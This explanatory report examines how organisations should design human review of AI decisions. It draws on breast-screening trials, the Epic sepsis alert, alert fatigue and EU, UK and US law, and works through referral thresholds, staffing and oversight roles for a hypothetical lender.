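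The AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lund University adds that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

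Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, epocrates reports. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 against 93. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether the new method was materially worse, and found that it was not. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Since every image still had one reader, removing second readings could have cut the workload by at most about half.

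The formula helps to explain why this can work. A second radiologist adds most where there are the most cancers to find, and the top score picks out such images well. In a retrospective study of the software version that MASAI used, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had the top score of 10, but only 45.0% of the cancers that appeared between screenings did. If any of the rest were already visible on the screening image, a single radiologist would have had to spot them, perhaps while reassured by the low score.

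In MASAI, radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, which agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that AI usually helps people. MASAI does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an additional reader. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and an image with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had marked it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading. Triple reading lets the radiologists form their initial judgments independently of the AI, but two of them must still read every image. A screening programme short of radiologists would gain more from MASAI's approach.

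### The case against correcting the AI

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. The article argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. It also rejects the view that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". The argument covers mental work such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing treatment, but not surgery or other physical procedures. The article predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, of these mental tasks by 2030.

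Emanuel and co-authors give two reasons why doctors would make things worse. People tend to distrust and overrule algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to do this. Doctors may also lose skill as they come to rely on AI, as researchers have already observed among specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. In the formula, the first effect raises *f* and the second lowers *d*.

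Medical Economics summarises the evidence that AI is overtaking doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose doctors adjusted it took more than 56.

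These studies compare AI with doctors, but none tests what happens when a doctor corrects the AI. For that step, the article relies on Vaccaro and colleagues and on the review of 52 clinical studies. Most of the comparisons also use written or simulated cases. The article acknowledges the reliance on simulations and notes that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or superior, including in cases with atypical features. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which tabulates recent trials, concludes that they show AI's ability advancing rapidly but do not establish its safety or effectiveness in real care.

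Two of the four co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI companies. The argument still follows from the formula whenever *e* is small enough, but it applies only where somebody has measured that the AI is consistently better on the patients it will serve. To justify dismissing its reviewers, the lender would need its own figures for *e*, *d* and *f* rather than a medical journal article.

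The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, disagrees with the article. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The association cites human connection, clinical judgement and doctors' role in making sure medicine uses the technology responsibly.

### What the formula leaves out

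The formula treats two wrong decisions as equally bad if they cost the same. Many people would disagree if one came from a person who could answer for it and the other from a system that nobody had supervised. An applicant whose home purchase fell through may want to know who made the decision and why, and to have that person face consequences for carelessness. This is a reason to make somebody responsible even if doing so does not lower the error rate.

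However, putting a person's name on a decision can also move the blame to someone who could not have prevented the mistake. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient could receive unnecessary treatment. Overruling it takes extra documentation and reassurance, and exposes the doctor to liability if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably catch the errors. They agree with Emanuel and co-authors that doctors are a poor safeguard, but they are concerned about the doctors and patients who have to rely on that safeguard.

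People may also want to be heard by someone who can understand their situation, particularly when the decision is serious. Even a correct refusal can feel degrading if no person considered what the applicant had to say. Meeting this need requires someone the applicant can talk to, so an officer who spends 12 minutes with a file and never contacts the applicant does not meet it, however accurate the review.

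The formula can partly account for unusual circumstances, because they can make the system less accurate. Suppose an applicant had no income for three months because they donated a kidney to a sister. The lender's system has probably seen few such cases, and *e* may be very high for them. But the system may still give a confident score and not refer the application to an officer, since the bank statements look like those of someone who lost a job. Only the applicant knows the difference, so they need a way to tell an officer who can act on it.

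Nobody can put a reliable dollar value on being heard, so the lender has to decide separately how much human contact to offer. At the same hourly cost, 200 half-hour conversations a month with applicants who ask for one would cost $3,000, compared with $60,000 for reviewing all 10,000 files.

### Where the law requires a person

In some cases the law determines whether a person must be involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention,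 give their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender with customers in the EU can therefore have a loan officer with real influence over the result make each decision, or it can automate decisions under one of the exceptions and keep staff available for people who object. The contract exception is the obvious one for loans, but it requires automation to be "necessary", which is open to dispute when loan officers could do the same work.

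The EU may settle that dispute in lenders' favour. A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could make them. It would keep the existing right not to be subject to automated decisions and the right to human intervention. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 had reworded the article as a list of conditions under which such decisions are permitted. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to that move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

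The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects that in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

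The AI Act's general rule on human oversight does not oblige the lender to have an officer check every application. The rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

A much stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. From December 2027, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border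 control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

Two checks can be far better than one if they are independent. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm only 9%. But if each wrongly rejects 1% of true matches, about 2% will be rejected by at least one of them. That is a good trade-off when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake, and smaller still if the second checker can see what the first decided.

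Some US states reserve certain health insurance decisions for clinicians. Insurers use software to assess whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review such denials individually.

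These laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve treatment automatically. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without care. The lender could copy this arrangement by letting the system approve loans and sending every recommended refusal to an officer. If 30% of recommendations were refusals, officers would review 3,000 a month, costing $18,000. But they would never see a wrong approval, which in lending can harm the customer as well as the lender.

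## Setting referral thresholds and staffing the review

Suppose the lender lets its system settle routine applications and refer the doubtful ones to loan officers. The lender then needs a rule for which applications to refer and enough staff to review them. It has to plan the two together, because referring more applications leaves less time for each one unless it adds staff.

### How a score becomes a queue

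An officer who examines the file is most likely to reverse a recommendation when the estimated default risk is close to the 10% limit. The lender refers applications with an estimated risk between 8% and 13% under rule A, and between 6% and 17% under rule B. It can test both rules on past files whose right answers it knows. Suppose the two rules would give the following results for a month with 10,000 applications and 600 wrong recommendations.

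| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications referred | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 360 | 480 |
| Share of referred applications that are wrong | 18% | 12% |
| Wrong recommendations that no officer sees | 240 | 120 |

Of all recommendations, 6% are wrong (the base rate). Under rule A, officers open between five and six files for every error in the queue. Under rule B, they open more than eight, but half as many errors go through unreviewed.

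To choose between the rules, the lender should look at the 2,000 applications that only rule B refers. They contain 120 errors, or 6%, the same rate the lender would find by picking applications at random from the whole month. They may still be worth reviewing, because the formula for the value of review shows that skilled officers are worth their cost when more than about 3.5% of recommendations are wrong.

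A Scottish breast screening service faced the same choice with real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service used an AI tool to flag mammograms that two human readers had already cleared. At the setting the service used, the tool flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women's images for review, and staff found 11 more cancers. At a stricter setting, it would have flagged 896, and staff would have found ten. The extra 449 reviews therefore found one cancer, which many people would accept because most of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. At the lender, 449 reviews would cost $2,694, far more than the $400 it loses on a wrong decision.

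### Referral by doubt, by stakes and at random

Rules A and B refer cases based on uncertainty. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed that the algorithm settle the mammograms it was certain about and pass the others to a radiologist. A system that writes text may not produce a risk estimate, but the deployer can ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement is only a rough guide, since a model can misread a form the same way every time.

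The lender can also consider how much a mistake would cost when deciding which cases to refer. If a wrong decision on a large loan costs $3,000, a 2% chance of error means an expected loss of $60. If a wrong decision on an ordinary application costs $400, a 10% chance of error means an expected loss of $40. The large loan should go to an officer first, even though the system is less likely to be wrong about it.

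Neither method finds mistakes that the system makes confidently on ordinary loans. Suppose an employer changes its payslips and the system starts to read weekly pay as monthly pay. Applicants with good incomes now appear to earn about a quarter of their actual pay, and the system estimates their default risk at 40%. That is far from the 10% limit, so no officer sees the refusals.

The officers' corrections won't reveal the problem either, because they cover only referred cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a system uses such corrections to adjust its own referral rule. If a few early reviews happen to make one confidence level look reliable, the system stops referring cases at that level and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. The paper proposes an algorithm that treats every level as unreliable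 until enough reviews show otherwise. A simpler remedy is to send officers a random sample of the cases the rule would not refer.

The lender also needs the random sample to estimate how many errors escape review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) evaluates a referral rule by the share of all errors that do. Under rule A that share is 240 out of 600, or 40%, but once the system is live, the lender can estimate the 240 only from files that officers open at random.

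The rarer the errors are, the more files need checking to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether researchers understand work that AI has done for them, calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail. Under rule A, 3% of the 8,000 unreferred recommendations are wrong, so by the same calculation, a 99% chance of finding at least one error requires checking 152 files.

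Measuring the error rate takes more files than finding one error. A random sample of 200 files would contain about six errors, and the lender could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1% and 6%. After six months and 1,200 files, the range would narrow to about 2% to 4%.

The lender should also avoid drawing equal numbers of cases from each confidence level when some levels contain far more cases than others. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), researchers used 200 human-checked answers to estimate a language model's accuracy on a standard test. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they drew equally from each level, and by 2.5 points when they drew in proportion to each level's size.

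Even a small random sample can reveal a single fault that causes many errors. If the new payslip causes 80 of the 240 unseen errors, a random sample of 200 files in the first month has about an 87% chance of including at least one of those 80. An officer who recognises the cause can then search for every application with that payslip.

### How many reviewers the lender needs

The lender has 400 staff hours a month to review referred applications. Rule A allows 12 minutes for each of its 2,000 cases, and rule B allows six minutes for each of its 4,000. Assume that officers catch 70% of wrong recommendations when they have 12 minutes per case and 50% when they have six. These rates are invented for the example, and the comparison depends on them.

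| With 400 hours a month | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations in the queue | 360 | 480 |
| Assumed catch rate | 70% | 50% |
| Errors corrected | 252 | 240 |

Officers review 120 more wrong recommendations under rule B than under rule A, but correct 12 fewer. They also review more correct recommendations, so they have more chances to introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations they review under either rule, they introduce about 16 errors under rule A and 35 under rule B.

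Rule B would do better if six-minute reviews caught more than about 56% of errors, after allowing for the spoiled recommendations. The lender can find out by testing officers on past files at both speeds. Published research is little help in estimating this figure. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, show that a referral system can improve accuracy by sending people fewer cases as they tire, but they simulated the tired people. In one scenario the simulated people's accuracy falls from a peak of 95% towards 50%, and in another from 100% towards 70%.

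With more staff, the lender could use rule B and keep the 12 minutes. Suppose each officer has 110 hours a month left for reviewing after leave, training and other duties.

- Rule A needs 2,000 × 12 minutes = 400 hours. Dividing by 110 gives 3.6, so the lender needs four people.
- Rule B needs 4,000 × 12 minutes = 800 hours. Dividing by 110 gives 7.3, so it needs eight.

At 12 minutes a case, officers would correct 336 errors under rule B, 84 more than under rule A. The additional corrections save $33,600 a month, but the lender pays $12,000 for the extra 400 hours and loses about $7,500 when officers wrongly change correct recommendations. The net gain is roughly $14,000 a month, so on these figures the lender should use rule B if it can hire the staff, and otherwise rule A.

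These staff numbers leave little room for busy weeks. Under rule A, four people have 440 hours, and the random sample of 200 files takes up the 40 hours left after the referrals. The team can complete about 105 reviews per working day, which is exactly the number that the rule and the sample require. If 30 extra cases a day arrive for one week, the team falls 150 cases behind and stays behind until a quieter week. That backlog is nearly a day and a half of work, and the lender has promised an answer in two working days. A fifth person would clear it in about six days.

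### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have long dealt with alerts that are mostly wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so it was right in 12% of the stays it flagged and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed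 the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more patients with sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

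The results also show how much the base rate matters. The new model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet a flagged patient was less likely to have sepsis in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), because 1.8% of the Cleveland patients developed sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. If 6.4% of MetroHealth's patients had developed sepsis and the model's error rates there had stayed the same, about half of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis.

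A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set its at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The lender should be equally wary of a provider's default threshold or one recommended by another lender.

The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on what is counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted every prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience. If the lender's system rescores an application after each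 new document, the lender should likewise plan staffing around the number of reviews, not applicants.

Hospitals often reduce the load by muting repeat alerts for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to tell patients at risk from others fell almost to chance. They suggest this was probably because a false alert early in the stay silenced a correct one nearer the onset of sepsis. A hospital should test a muting rule on its own records before relying on it.

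A queue can also grow while the threshold stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around the arrival of Covid-19. Within about three weeks of each health system's first case, the number of patients had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. A recession could similarly lengthen the lender's queue by moving many more applicants close to the 10% limit.

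### What people do when the queue is too long

Staff who receive too many alerts tend to stop reading them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an American health system whose software interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours of their time, or less than five seconds per alert. It also cites research in which staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, and in some hospitals staff had switched alarms off.

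It is harder to show that the number of alerts causes the inattention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than ten. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses on the busiest wards may get more alerts and also have less time for each. Relevance and timing matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason.

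Software development provides a detailed record of how AI can increase reviewers' workloads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many code changes per engineer. Other developers normally review each change before it goes into the product. By April 2026, changes per active developer had doubled. The company's total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

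| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers absorbed the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Waiting times appeared to recover only because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that reviewers commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

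He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Faults that take a year to surface would not appear in these figures. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, so it is good evidence of how reviewers respond to overload but weak evidence about the harm that follows. The lender would have even less warning, because a wrongly refused applicant usually goes elsewhere, while a developer can see that a program has crashed. Staff who must approve each action of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can face a similar overload.

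### Signs of an understaffed queue

The lender's case software probably records when officers open and close each file, which is enough to spot most problems. Early signs include a steady fall in minutes per case, a rise in the age of the oldest waiting file (even if the average wait looks normal), and bursts of approvals, such as an officer closing 40 files in the last 20 minutes of the day. The share of approvals without a written reason is also worth tracking.

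A short review can still be careful. In the Scottish screening study, staff found three of the 11 extra cancers in reviews that took 30 seconds or less. The lender should therefore compare review times for similar files, since shorter times may only mean that the cases have become easier. Overrides are also ambiguous. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a nurse may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception. It advises managers to look at response times, reasons and later harm alongside the override rate.

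### What to do about an overloaded queue

The quickest remedy is to refer fewer cases. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the volume by 75%. If they removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of the remaining 12 would have been clinically significant. For the lender, going from rule B to rule A would leave another 120 errors a month unseen. Someone with authority over the risk should openly decide whether to accept that loss, because otherwise officers will make the choice themselves by skimming cases.

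The threshold can also move with the backlog. In the model that Saketos and colleagues analyse, which assumes reviewers never make mistakes, the best rule refers a case only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of delaying later cases. Under this rule, the lender, for whom an error costs $400 and a review costs $6, should refer any application with more than a 1.5% chance of error when the queue is empty. If the backlog is long enough that each additional case causes $30 worth of delay, the threshold rises to 9%. This uses officers' time efficiently, but two applicants with identical files would be treated differently depending on the day they applied. A lender that finds this unfair can keep the threshold fixed and bring in trained staff from other teams during peaks.

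Hiring solves a lasting shortage of officers, though new ones need time to learn the work. The lender can reduce the number of new applications sooner, for instance by pausing its advertising. Promising an answer in four days instead of two helps with a busy week, but if more cases arrive each month than officers can review, the backlog will keep growing and the lender will eventually miss any deadline it sets.

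The lender can also use the system for fewer types of application. If seasonal workers' applications fill much of the queue and the system's recommendations for them are often wrong, checking a recommendation may take officers as long as deciding the application themselves. The lender could then have officers decide those applications without the system.

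## Assigning oversight roles, training and authority

An officer who corrects one misread payslip may suspect that the system is misreading every payslip from the same employer, but would probably lack the authority to search for the others or switch the system off. The lender has to assign both tasks to named people before launch.

### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for dividing the work of oversight. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany for researchers in psychology, law, computer science and related fields. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so staff who merely work near an AI system are not overseeing it, and an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it.

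The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. At the lender, the task layer consists of the lending decision, the system, the officers who use it, and the rules and deadlines they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor the task layer, with their own tools and procedures. One person can have a role in both. For example, an officer who decides an application is also overseeing the system if they notice that it misread a payslip and disregard its recommendation.

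Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing results over days or weeks and changing the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In their example of a tool that checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for trends across many. If the trend is bad, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

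Overseers in every layer repeat the same cycle, in which they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose the lender's risk analyst sees that refusals of people paid weekly have doubled. The analyst opens a few files to find out whether these applicants are riskier or the system is misreading their pay, decides that the system is misreading it, and has all such applications sent to officers. The next week's figures show whether that worked. An overseer who cannot fix a problem can intervene by passing it to another layer.

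Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing, if nobody notices it, or if the person who notices it misunderstands it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no workable action exists. The right remedy depends on which of these causes is present. If officers miss the system's errors in reading payslips because their screen shows only its income figure, adding the payslip to the screen will help them, but more training will not.

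Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it clarified who was responsible for what and exposed problems that might have gone unnoticed. But the people who filled it in were co-authors of the paper, and nobody measured whether oversight improved afterwards. The template is a reasonable checklist, but there is no evidence yet that organisations using it make fewer mistakes.

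### What an overseer needs

A job title does not make anyone an effective overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
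- Self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out, which requires attention and freedom from undue pressure.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer's power to intervene has to work in practice. Sterz and colleagues give two examples where it doesn't, a stop button that is broken and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. At the lender, an officer might be free to accept a recommendation alone but need a manager's signature to reject it. If the manager is hard to reach and the deadline is two days away, the officer has little real power to override the recommendation.

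Self-control can fail through no fault of the person. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The lender's analyst would be in a similar position if the job were to watch a chart that almost never changes. A more reliable approach would be an automatic alert when refusals for any type of applicant move outside their usual range.

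The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment. They describe individuals, so a team whose members all meet them can still miss a problem that no one's job covers. The conditions are useful in practice because the lender can check them before launch. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, which is closer to what the lender cares about but requires results from live use.

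### Roles at the lender

The lender fills four roles. The hours for the last three are invented, like the lender's other figures.

| Role | Who | Information needed | Powers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews cases | Loan officers | The full file; what the score means; where the system is known to be weak | Approve, refuse or change the loan whatever the system recommends; report a suspected fault | 12 minutes a case, 440 hours a month in all |
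| Watches patterns | Risk analyst | Weekly refusals, overrides and random-sample results, by type of income, document and customer | Send any type of application to officers; order a search of past decisions; question the provider | Two days a week |
| May suspend the system | Head of lending, or a named deputy | The analyst's reports; a plan for working without the system | Stop the system for one type of application or for all | On call in working hours |
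| Answers to the regulator | Compliance officer | Logs, the provider's documents, a record of faults and what staff did about them | Order a suspension; notify the provider and the authorities | Two days a month |

Two people can stop the system because the head of lending may be reluctant to, since a suspension slows lending and their bonus may depend on loan volume. Similarly, in the framework's hiring example, both the technician who monitors the system and the compliance officers can stop it.

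The faster a system can cause harm, the further down the organization the authority to stop it should go. In the framework's air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system because waiting for a manager's approval could endanger aircraft in flight. A loan application can wait an hour, so the lender's officers can report a fault and let someone who understands the full effect of a suspension decide whether to suspend the system.

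A plan for working without the system is as important as the authority to suspend it. About 476 applications arrive each working day, and the team can complete about 105 reviews. If an officer needs the same 12 minutes to decide an application without the system, each day of full suspension adds about 370 applications to the backlog. A head of lending with no plan for that backlog will be tempted to wait for more evidence while wrong refusals continue. Partial suspension is much easier. If it covers only the 80 applications a month that include one employer's payslips, officers would decide only about four more a day.

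The compliance officer's role becomes more formal in December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply to credit scoring. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, deployers must report risks, and the rule for serious incidents is stricter. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Somebody should be assigned to keep those contact details, with a deputy, before an incident happens.

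### How a problem falls between two overseers

The hiring example shows what can go wrong even when every oversight role is assigned. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, and they are even less accurate for applicants whose first language is not English, who may therefore get lower scores than they deserve. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors. A technician monitors the scores of different groups over time, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems concern fairness.

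When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for this case, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse across two formally designated overseers. In the completed form, every overseer reports to the others and decides at their own discretion whether to intervene, but the form specifies no level of error at which a particular person must act. The air traffic example also lists unclear responsibility between controllers and supervisors as a possible cause of failure.

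The same thing could happen with the new payslip format that leads the lender's system to refuse 80 sound applicants in a month without referring any of them. Officers would see about two of these cases in the random sample of 200 files. They would correct those and assume that the analyst watches for patterns. The analyst would see refusals rise from 30% to 30.8% of all applications, which is within the normal monthly variation, and assume that officers would have reported anything odd. About 78 applicants would still be wrongly refused, even though the officers and the analyst had done their jobs as written.

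The lender can close this gap with a rule for handing problems over. An officer who finds an error whose cause could affect other applicants reports it to the analyst the same day, even after correcting the file. The analyst then owns the problem, searches for similar files within two working days, and records either a correction or a reason for doing nothing. Each problem should have one owner at any time. Adding a third overseer would not help, since each overseer could be even more confident that somebody else was dealing with it.

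### When human involvement counts in law

The law also asks whether a person's involvement is real, but the consequences of the answer vary between jurisdictions.

| Law | What the person must have or do | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Have competence, training, authority and support | Whether the deployer of a high-risk system complies |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence on the result | Whether the decision counts as solely automated |
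| UK data protection law | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Whether the safeguards for automated decisions apply |
| California | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Whether the rules cover the system at all |
| Colorado | Have authority and training, consider primary evidence, and not default to the output | Whether a review that an applicant requests is adequate |

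The AI Act splits the work between provider and deployer. Under Article 14(4), according to the European Commission, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
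- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to use these abilities, and to support those overseers. A lender could buy a system with an excellent override function and still break this rule by assigning oversight to a trainee who is afraid to use it.

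Under the GDPR, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan (case C-634/21). The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would fully answer for the automated step, because the agency would fall outside the article and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

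A lender with EU customers therefore cannot rely on an officer's signature on each refusal. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the share of recommendations that officers override is a poor guide, because if 94% of recommendations are right, careful officers will follow nearly all of them. Records of which documents officers opened and their reasons for each decision would be better evidence of independent judgement.

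In Britain, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not define that phrase precisely, but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A credit score is a typical example, so a British lender that relies heavily on one will probably need the safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to obtain human intervention.

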